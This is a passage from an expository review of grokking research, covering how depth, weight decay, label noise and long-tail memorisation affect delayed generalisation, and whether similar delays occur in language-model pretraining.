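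*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tested transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. Ordinary transformers had trouble combining facts in new ways, but those with repeated layers learned to do so in three stages. They first memorised the training data, then generalised to questions like those in training, and finally combined facts that they had not seen combined before. With more repetitions at test time, they could also answer questions that required more steps than any in their training data. Too many repetitions made the answers worse, which limited how many steps they could handle. Repeating layers adds computation steps but no parameters, so at least on this task the benefit of depth does not depend on having more parameters.

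A network with enough layers can also lack the right training examples. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), another study of artificial facts, suggests that its results could explain why language models often can't use facts they learned separately to answer multi-step questions.

### Finding the rule in deeper networks

If a shallow network can already express a rule, extra layers matter only through their effect on training. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained fully connected networks of three depths on addition modulo 97, using 20 per cent of the pairs for at most 400,000 steps. They measured the delay between reaching 99 per cent accuracy on the training pairs and reaching it on the unseen pairs.

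| Layers | Width | Design | Runs that generalised | Delay in those runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | plain | 4 of 5 | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 |
| 4 | 256 | plain | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 512 | with stabilising features | 3 of 5 | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000 |

The stabilising features were a cap on the size of the gradient, a step that rescales the values inside the network, and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Manir and Rupa conclude that adding layers does not steadily help or hinder grokking, and that deeper networks need such features to grok.

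The table is weak evidence that extra layers shorten the delay. The average delay was 72,000 steps with two layers and about 33,000 with eight, but one slow two-layer run accounts for the difference. Without it, the two-layer average is 26,000. Both averages also leave out the runs that never generalised, which were more common with eight layers. The eight-layer network was also twice as wide and had a different design, with two fully connected layers in each block.

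The four-layer networks failed to learn their training data, never reaching 99 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, so this was not a case of memorising the answers and then missing the rule. Manir and Rupa first suggest that a memorised solution had become too entrenched, but later in the same paper they attribute the failure to weight decay too strong for the network to memorise at all.

Manir and Rupa's other experiments support the later explanation. With twice the width, a quarter of the weight decay and three times the learning rate, all five four-layer networks generalised, after an average delay of 45,600 steps. Raising the weight decay to half its original value cut the wider network's average delay to 26,800 steps, but at the full original value the network could not fit its training data within 60,000 steps. When the researchers kept the original width, weight decay and learning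 rate and changed only the formula by which each neuron responds to its input, two of five four-layer networks generalised with one alternative formula and three of five with another.

A four-layer network can therefore learn modular addition. However, the two-layer network could fit its data under settings where the four-layer one could not, so depth did affect which settings worked. One plausible reason is that weight decay shrinks the weights of every layer, which weakens the signal at each layer, so the same weight decay does more harm in a deeper network. Manir and Rupa did not test this.

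Other choices changed the delay more clearly than depth did. In four-layer networks with otherwise the same settings, the average delay was 45,600 steps with one neuron formula and 196,800 with another. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000.

Manir and Rupa also compared the four-layer network with a one-layer transformer. With the best weight decay for each, the transformer's delay averaged 1.9 times the four-layer network's over five runs, which they regard as a moderate effect of architecture. But the transformer's delays varied widely, and they averaged 24,000 steps in three earlier runs with the same settings, slightly less than the four-layer network's average. Both networks ended up with representations built from a few frequencies. All five runs of each also generalised on modular multiplication.

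### Later generalisation in deeper image classifiers

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST images of handwritten digits. As in *Omnigrok*, they used large starting weights and weak weight decay to delay generalisation. With 5,000 training images, deeper networks took longer to fit the training data and to generalise.

With 7,000 images, the four-layer network generalised without a noticeable delay. In the 8-layer and 12-layer networks, test accuracy first rose along with training accuracy, then rose again after the network had fitted its training data. The first rise came later in the 12-layer network and reached a lower accuracy. Both deeper networks had already learned something general before they finished fitting the data, so a single delay between fitting and generalising doesn't describe these runs well.

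Fan and colleagues suggest that compression in the later layers causes the delay. They counted the independent patterns in each layer's responses and found that later layers tended to have fewer. With 5,000 images, the compressed part was one layer long in the four-layer network and six in the 12-layer one. Earlier work had linked a long compressed part to worse generalisation. The number of patterns fell at about the time test accuracy rose, but Fan and colleagues did not test whether changing the compression would change the delay.

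The large starting weights are another possible explanation for the deeper network's longer delay. Fan and colleagues multiplied the usual starting weights by eight at every depth. In a network of this kind, that multiplies the starting output by roughly eight for each layer, or about 4,000 with 4 layers and 70 billion with 12. On Kumar and colleagues' account, a larger output keeps a network longer in the lazy regime, in which it fits the data with its starting features. The longer delay might therefore disappear if the outputs started at the same size.

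All the networks in this experiment had 400 neurons per layer, so going from 4 to 12 layers added about 1.3 million weights. The experiment therefore varied parameter count as well as depth.

### How to isolate the effect of depth

Holding the parameter count constant stops it from confounding a comparison of depths, but deeper networks must then be narrower. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye compared transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers at roughly equal parameter counts. The ten-layer networks had to be less than half as wide as the two-layer ones, so their layers passed less information to each other. For each depth and each of five primes, Song and Ye looked for the size at which consistent grokking begins and the size at which memorising becomes as fast as generalising. They could locate both sizes in only two of the 25 combinations, one with two layers and one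 with six, which is too few to draw conclusions about depth.

No single comparison can add ordinary layers while keeping both parameter count and width constant, so a better experiment would combine several comparisons on the same examples.

1. Train networks that repeat one block of layers one, two, four or eight times. The number of successive steps then changes while the width and the number of weights stay the same.
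2. Train networks with separate weights in each layer, once at constant width and once at a constant parameter count. If depth helps only when the layers share weights, the benefit may come from sharing, as it did for the reserved facts in Wang and colleagues' experiment.
3. Use the same residual connections and rescaling at every depth, including the shallowest, and set the starting weights so that all outputs begin at a similar size.
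4. Search for the best learning rate and weight decay separately at each depth, with the same number of trials. A single setting for all depths can favour one of them, as it did with the four-layer networks.
5. Run many random seeds, and count runs that don't generalise as failures instead of leaving them out of the average.

The experiment should include both modular addition and two-step composition. One layer can express modular addition, so any effect of depth there must come from training. For two-step composition, one could also give a shallow network the linking entity as an extra input. If it then answered new questions correctly, the problem would be either that it cannot carry out the first step or that training does not find a way to do so. To distinguish these, an experimenter could look for explicit weights that let the shallow network answer without the extra input, as Gromov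 did for addition. If such weights exist and the network keeps the rule when training continues from them, it can express the rule, and its failure from random starting weights comes from training.

Training on random labels would show how depth affects the time needed to memorise. Adding layers could speed up memorising and generalising together, in which case the final circuit might stay the same and depth would change the outcome only of short runs. A shallow network could also fail to fit the training data at all, as happened in some four-layer runs, and such a network has not learned a memorising circuit either. To support the common claim about depth, a shallow network has to fit its training data but fail on new questions, and a deeper one with the same data, number of weights and training time has to get those questions right.

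## Where the two-circuit picture breaks down

Storing answers and learning the rule are nearly the only two options for a network trained on modular addition, because every answer follows from one exact rule and a stored answer helps with at most one other pair, the same two numbers in reverse order. This either/or distinction fits most other data less well. A language has broad rules, narrow rules and exceptions, and a collection of photographs contains rare objects as well as wrong labels.

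### Rules that cover fewer and fewer cases

In *The generalization phase diagram*, Dmitry Vaintrob constructs a task whose rules range from broad to extremely narrow. The inputs are strings of ten letters from an alphabet of n letters. The right answer is 1 if the string begins with any prefix on a fixed list, and 0 otherwise. The list contains one single-letter prefix, n prefixes of two letters, n² of three letters and so on. The prefixes are random, except that none begins with a shorter one on the list. For n = 100, the numbers are as follows.

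| Prefix length | Prefixes to store | Strings that each prefix covers | Strings that all of them cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

A program that always answers 0 is wrong on 10 per cent of strings. Storing the single-letter prefix cuts the error to 9 per cent, and storing the hundred two-letter prefixes as well cuts it to 8. Each further percentage point takes a hundred times as much storage as the one before.

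An entry for a three-letter prefix is an arbitrary fact that the program has to store, yet it gives the right answer for 10¹⁴ different strings. It looks like memorisation compared with the single-letter entry and like a rule compared with a list of complete strings, so no particular prefix length marks where memorising begins.

However, rules that are too narrow for the size of the training set lose their advantage over single stored examples, even if they would help on new data. With a million training strings, a three-letter prefix matches one of them on average, so storing the prefix reduces the training error no more than storing that string would. Longer prefixes reduce it even less. Vaintrob calls this the infrared catastrophe, a term borrowed from physics.

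In Vaintrob's example, French verbs also follow rules of different breadth. The rule for regular verbs ending in -er turns *parler* into *je parle*, but it gives the wrong form for *aller*, so a speaker has to learn *je vais* separately. A language model that generalises well must store such exceptions too. It can then use *je vais* in new sentences, so the stored entry isn't a memorising circuit in the strict sense, which would help only on particular training examples. Because irregular verbs are about equally common in training and test text, comparing training and test accuracy can't show which verbs the model conjugates by rule and which it has stored one by one.

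The prefix task is simpler than real data in two ways. Its broadest rule also takes the least capacity to store, whereas the rule for modular addition takes far more capacity than a single stored answer. Vaintrob also expects the number of exceptions in real text to grow as a power of the desired precision, which is slower than the exponential growth in the prefix task. He expects millions of such behaviours to overlap in a large language model, so that no single transition from exceptions to rules would stand out.

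### Wrong answers stored beside the rule

Networks also have to store answers when their training data contain mistakes. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half of all possible pairs, about 4,700, for training and replaced 35 per cent of the labels, roughly 1,650, with random ones, nearly all of which were wrong.

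Without weight decay or other regularisation, the network memorised almost all the wrong labels and still got nearly every unseen pair right. It used stored answers for the wrong labels and the rule for the unseen pairs, so neither replaced the other.

To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that the rule for modular addition needs periodic weights. They split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio,

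IPR = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₉₇²,

where s₁ to s₉₇ are the shares of the total squared size that belong to each frequency. The ratio is 1 if a single frequency accounts for everything and 1/97 if all contribute equally. Each neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input number and one for the output, and its score is the average over the three. In the network that both memorised and generalised, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low.

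Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while accuracy on correct training labels and unseen pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic ones, accuracy on correct training labels and unseen pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The network therefore used the rule for most correctly labelled training examples and separate neurons for the wrong labels.

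Weight decay changed this division of labour.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | between 70 and 90% | near 100% |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% |
| 20 | falls to chance | reaches 100%, then falls to chance |

With a weight decay of 15, training accuracy dropped to the share of correct labels, because the network now gave the true sums for the mislabelled pairs and these counted as errors. In regularised runs, the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training labels and unseen pairs, and then abruptly lost the memorised wrong labels. At a weight decay of 20, the weights kept shrinking until the network lost the addition rule as well.

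This fits the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, except that their theory compares two circuits that both fit the training data, whereas here the rule fits only 65 per cent of it. A stored mistake reduces the loss on one example in 4,700, and only if it outweighs the rule's answer, while weight decay penalises its weights at every step. Strong enough weight decay can therefore remove stored answers even when nothing else in the network can produce them.

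Other kinds of regularisation had similar effects. Dropout, like weight decay, left more periodic neurons and fewer non-periodic ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, kept the memorising neurons but reduced their output. Only weight decay made one-layer transformers and three-layer networks ignore all the wrong labels. With too few training pairs or too many wrong labels, the two-layer network memorised everything and did not generalise.

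### When storing rare examples helps

A network trained on modular addition can discard every exception to the rule without becoming less accurate on new examples, because those exceptions are all mistakes, but some exceptions in natural data are correct. Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a network may have to store seemingly useless labels to predict as accurately as possible.

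His model treats the data as a mixture of many subgroups, some common and many rare. A classifier can't do well on a subgroup until it has seen at least one member. Suppose that 1,000 rare subgroups each make up 1 in 10,000 of all examples, and that the training set has 10,000 examples. About 368 of these subgroups will appear in it exactly once. Together they account for 3.7 per cent of new data, and a classifier that doesn't learn from single odd examples is much less likely to get those cases right. But a single odd example may also be mislabelled, and the training data often give no way to tell, so a classifier has to store the mislabelled examples in order to benefit from the useful ones.

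Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on image classifiers. For each training example they estimated

memorisation = P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it).

The researchers trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70 per cent of the images. For every image, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. They trained 2,000 networks in the same way on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

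About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Removing the high-scoring images, which are unusual, probably did more harm because typical images are easy to replace with others of the same class.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. On the 888 test images alone, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Each memorised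 image thus helped the network classify very few test images, as Feldman's model assumes.

Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets, because the strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs. Removing an image also removes anything general the network could have learned from it, though the narrow effect on test accuracy suggests that this mattered little. The same search found only 35 pairs in MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary much less.

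In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment, most of the memorising happened in the layers that also produce the general features. When they trained a network on the whole dataset, kept its earlier layers and retrained only the last layer on subsets of the data, only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class. This makes a clean division into two circuits less plausible here than in Doshi's networks.

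A memorisation score doesn't show whether storing an example is worthwhile. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both score highly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that storing labels can make predictions worse when many of them are wrong. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that storing rare examples can help a network combine rare features in new ways.

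Regularisation that suits modular addition may therefore harm performance on other tasks. Feldman and Zhang warn that methods which limit memorising will reduce accuracy most on groups with few examples in the training data. By the same reasoning, weight decay strong enough to remove wrong sums could also remove correct irregular forms such as *je vais*.

### Do small circuits merge into larger ones?

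If circuits range from single stored answers to broad rules, training might move gradually along that range. Quintin Pope proposed something like this in an online discussion in 2021 and 2022, soon after the first grokking experiments. He hypothesised that gradient descent favours general circuits because they give right answers on more of the training data. Training on an example strengthens the circuits that help with it. A circuit for one example is strengthened only when that example comes up, and training on the others weakens it in between.

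Pope used "general" to mean only that a circuit covers many training examples. In his illustration, a single attention head that stores two answers is more general than two heads that store one each, although neither arrangement helps on unseen data. He suggested that small circuits merge into slightly larger ones until the only way to cover more examples is to compute the true rule. Brief spikes in the training loss might occur when circuits merge. Pope presented this as an untested conjecture.

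Rohin Shah, later one of Varma's co-authors, had explained grokking differently. In his account, memorising functions are complicated, so a network might assign a probability of only about 0.95 to its memorised answers, whereas a simple rule could easily reach 0.99. On this view, a network that has memorised its data drifts almost at random until it reaches the rule, and its confidence then rises quickly.

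In his reply to Pope, Shah accepted that the gradual merging of shallow circuits is probably how most networks learn, and that it would explain the smooth loss curves of large models. He regarded grokking as the exception, which would occur when a few shallow circuits can't combine into a slightly more general one, so the network has to go straight from stored answers to the complete rule. He suggested that the time before grokking might also grow exponentially with a task's complexity, in which case researchers would have trained networks long enough to see it only on the simplest tasks.

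The participants tested one consequence of Shah's explanation. If a network becomes confident in the rule as soon as it learns it, raising the learning rate at that point should speed up the rest of the process. One reader saw this happen on modular addition. On modular division, a fivefold increase destroyed the network's progress, although the same high rate had worked well when used from the start of training. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, no increase helped. Shah conceded that the results counted against his explanation, but they came from a few informal runs.

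Nanda and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence against random drift, because the Fourier circuit grew steadily for thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved, but they don't show stored answers merging into that circuit. Pope's point about examples weakening one another between turns can't explain those runs, since the network trained on every training pair at every step. His other point still applies, because every pair strengthens a circuit that helps with all of them.

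The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes theoretical work by Saxe and Sodhani that supports this second point. In their analysis, the solution a network can learn fastest tends to dominate, and structure shared by many examples receives more frequent and more consistent updates than isolated facts. This alone would lead networks to learn the rule before they memorised, but in modular addition they often memorise first because the parts of the Fourier circuit achieve little until they work together. In the prefix task each entry is useful by itself, so we would expect a network to learn the broad prefixes early and the narrower ones without a long delay.

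### Delayed generalisation in language models

Language models learn from text containing rules that range from narrow to broad. They usually see most of this text only about once, so they have no small training set to fit before they generalise. Researchers who look for grokking in these models have to decide what counts as memorising and what counts as generalising, and their results depend heavily on that choice.

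Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 training passages and 10,000 benchmark questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on the benchmark questions.

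Li and colleagues report "local grokking" rather than grokking of the model as a whole. The model reached a low loss on different groups of passages at different times, and its accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. The delay was longer for groups that it fitted later. Mathematics and code required more memorised passages than the other areas before accuracy improved.

Li and colleagues inferred this delay by comparing training loss with benchmark accuracy. A low loss on a training passage doesn't show that the model has stored it because, as they acknowledge, the loss can settle before the model reaches that passage in training. The model must then be predicting the passage from what it learned elsewhere. The researchers grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them reliably, so a sharp rise in each group's accuracy is partly a product of the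 grouping. The extra instruction training may also affect when benchmark scores improve.

Their evidence of internal change doesn't depend on that comparison. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. After the loss on a passage settled, the routes that different passages took through the experts kept becoming more alike. This suggests that the model was finding more shared structure, although it doesn't prove that the model memorised the passages first.

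Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, observed a delay more directly, on a much smaller scale. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and tested them every 100 steps on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each pair, they took the short phrase that differed, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", and checked whether either version appeared word for word in the training text.

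In five areas of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80 per cent accuracy on pairs with a familiar phrase 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the other pairs. For irregular past participles, one of the five areas, the gap was 500 to 600 steps in all three runs. A model has to learn the form "gone" separately, but it can apply what it has learned to subjects it has never seen with that verb. It then uses a stored exception and a general pattern in the same sentence.

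Muckatira and colleagues compared the delays with those from 1,000 random divisions of the same test pairs, which rarely produced such long delays. This rules out group size as the explanation, but not differences between the phrases themselves. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier even without exact repetition. The study also can't show how widespread the effect is. Of 67 grammar tests, the models learned 19 too early and 27 too poorly to be useful. Only six passed all the selection steps, and one of those showed no delay.

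The result also differs from grokking in the narrow sense. The model never trained on the test sentences, it was never close to perfect on one group while at chance on the other, and the delay lasted hundreds of steps in a run in which most of the text appeared only once. The result shows that exposure to a phrase helps before the model applies the wider pattern reliably.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that generalisation can also come and go in much larger models. The study followed OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion, using prompts in which a tempting pattern conflicts with the right answer. In one test, the prompt lists solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. A model can continue the sequence or do the arithmetic.

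The larger OLMo3 model got 81 per cent of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such reversals mode-hopping and found them in several other tests. In one, the model had to identify a historical figure from scattered facts. It named him correctly about 90 per cent of the time at every late checkpoint, but its accuracy on further questions about his life swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next.

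They tested several less interesting explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the models were not getting better and worse at everything. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, which change more smoothly than right-or-wrong scores. One more training step hardly affected the results, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

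Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which prevail. In a small experiment on the sums test, they trained the larger OLMo3 model further on data selected to favour either the arithmetic or the sequence, and its behaviour settled in the intended direction. This supports their claim about the data, but it doesn't show that limited capacity causes the swings.

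The shallow behaviour in these tests differs from memorisation in modular addition. Continuing a sequence of numbers is a rule that works on countless new inputs, even though it is the wrong rule for this prompt, so both competing circuits generalise. Which circuit prevails also depends on the dataset. When film reviews came with reversed labels, so that "negative" meant praise, a checkpoint's success on one collection of reviews was only moderately correlated (0.43) with its success on another.

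These results also complicate the claims about size and training time. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the intended rule more often than the smaller one after the same number of tokens, but larger models had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared them at equal computation. A checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. The difference persisted after later training in mathematics, when the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on a test of difficult science questions and the later one scored 29.8 per cent.

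Simplicity didn't predict which checkpoints would generalise well either. Wen and colleagues tried several measures of complexity based on the models' internal responses and gradients. The measures' average correlations with generalisation were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers would have reached about 0.4, because the researchers picked the best layer for each measure. Checkpoints that generalised well could have simple or complex internal responses.

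### What is unusual about grokking experiments

The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues and a typical language model differ in several ways that affect whether a delay can occur.

| | Modular addition, p = 113 | Language-model pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | one rule, exact for all pairs | many rules, with exceptions |
| Training data | about 3,830 pairs | up to trillions of tokens |
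| Passes through the data | about 10,000 before generalising | about one |
| Errors in the data | none | many |

Clean data matter least of these conditions, since Doshi's networks grokked with a third of their labels wrong. A small dataset and repeated passes matter more, because grokking in the narrow sense requires a training set that the network can fit long before it generalises.

The change is so visible because the task has a single exact rule. Every unseen answer depends on the same circuit, so test accuracy can go from chance to 100 per cent at once. A language model learns thousands of patterns at different times, so a late improvement in one barely affects the average. In Muckatira and colleagues' models, the overall training loss fell smoothly while different points of grammar improved at different checkpoints.
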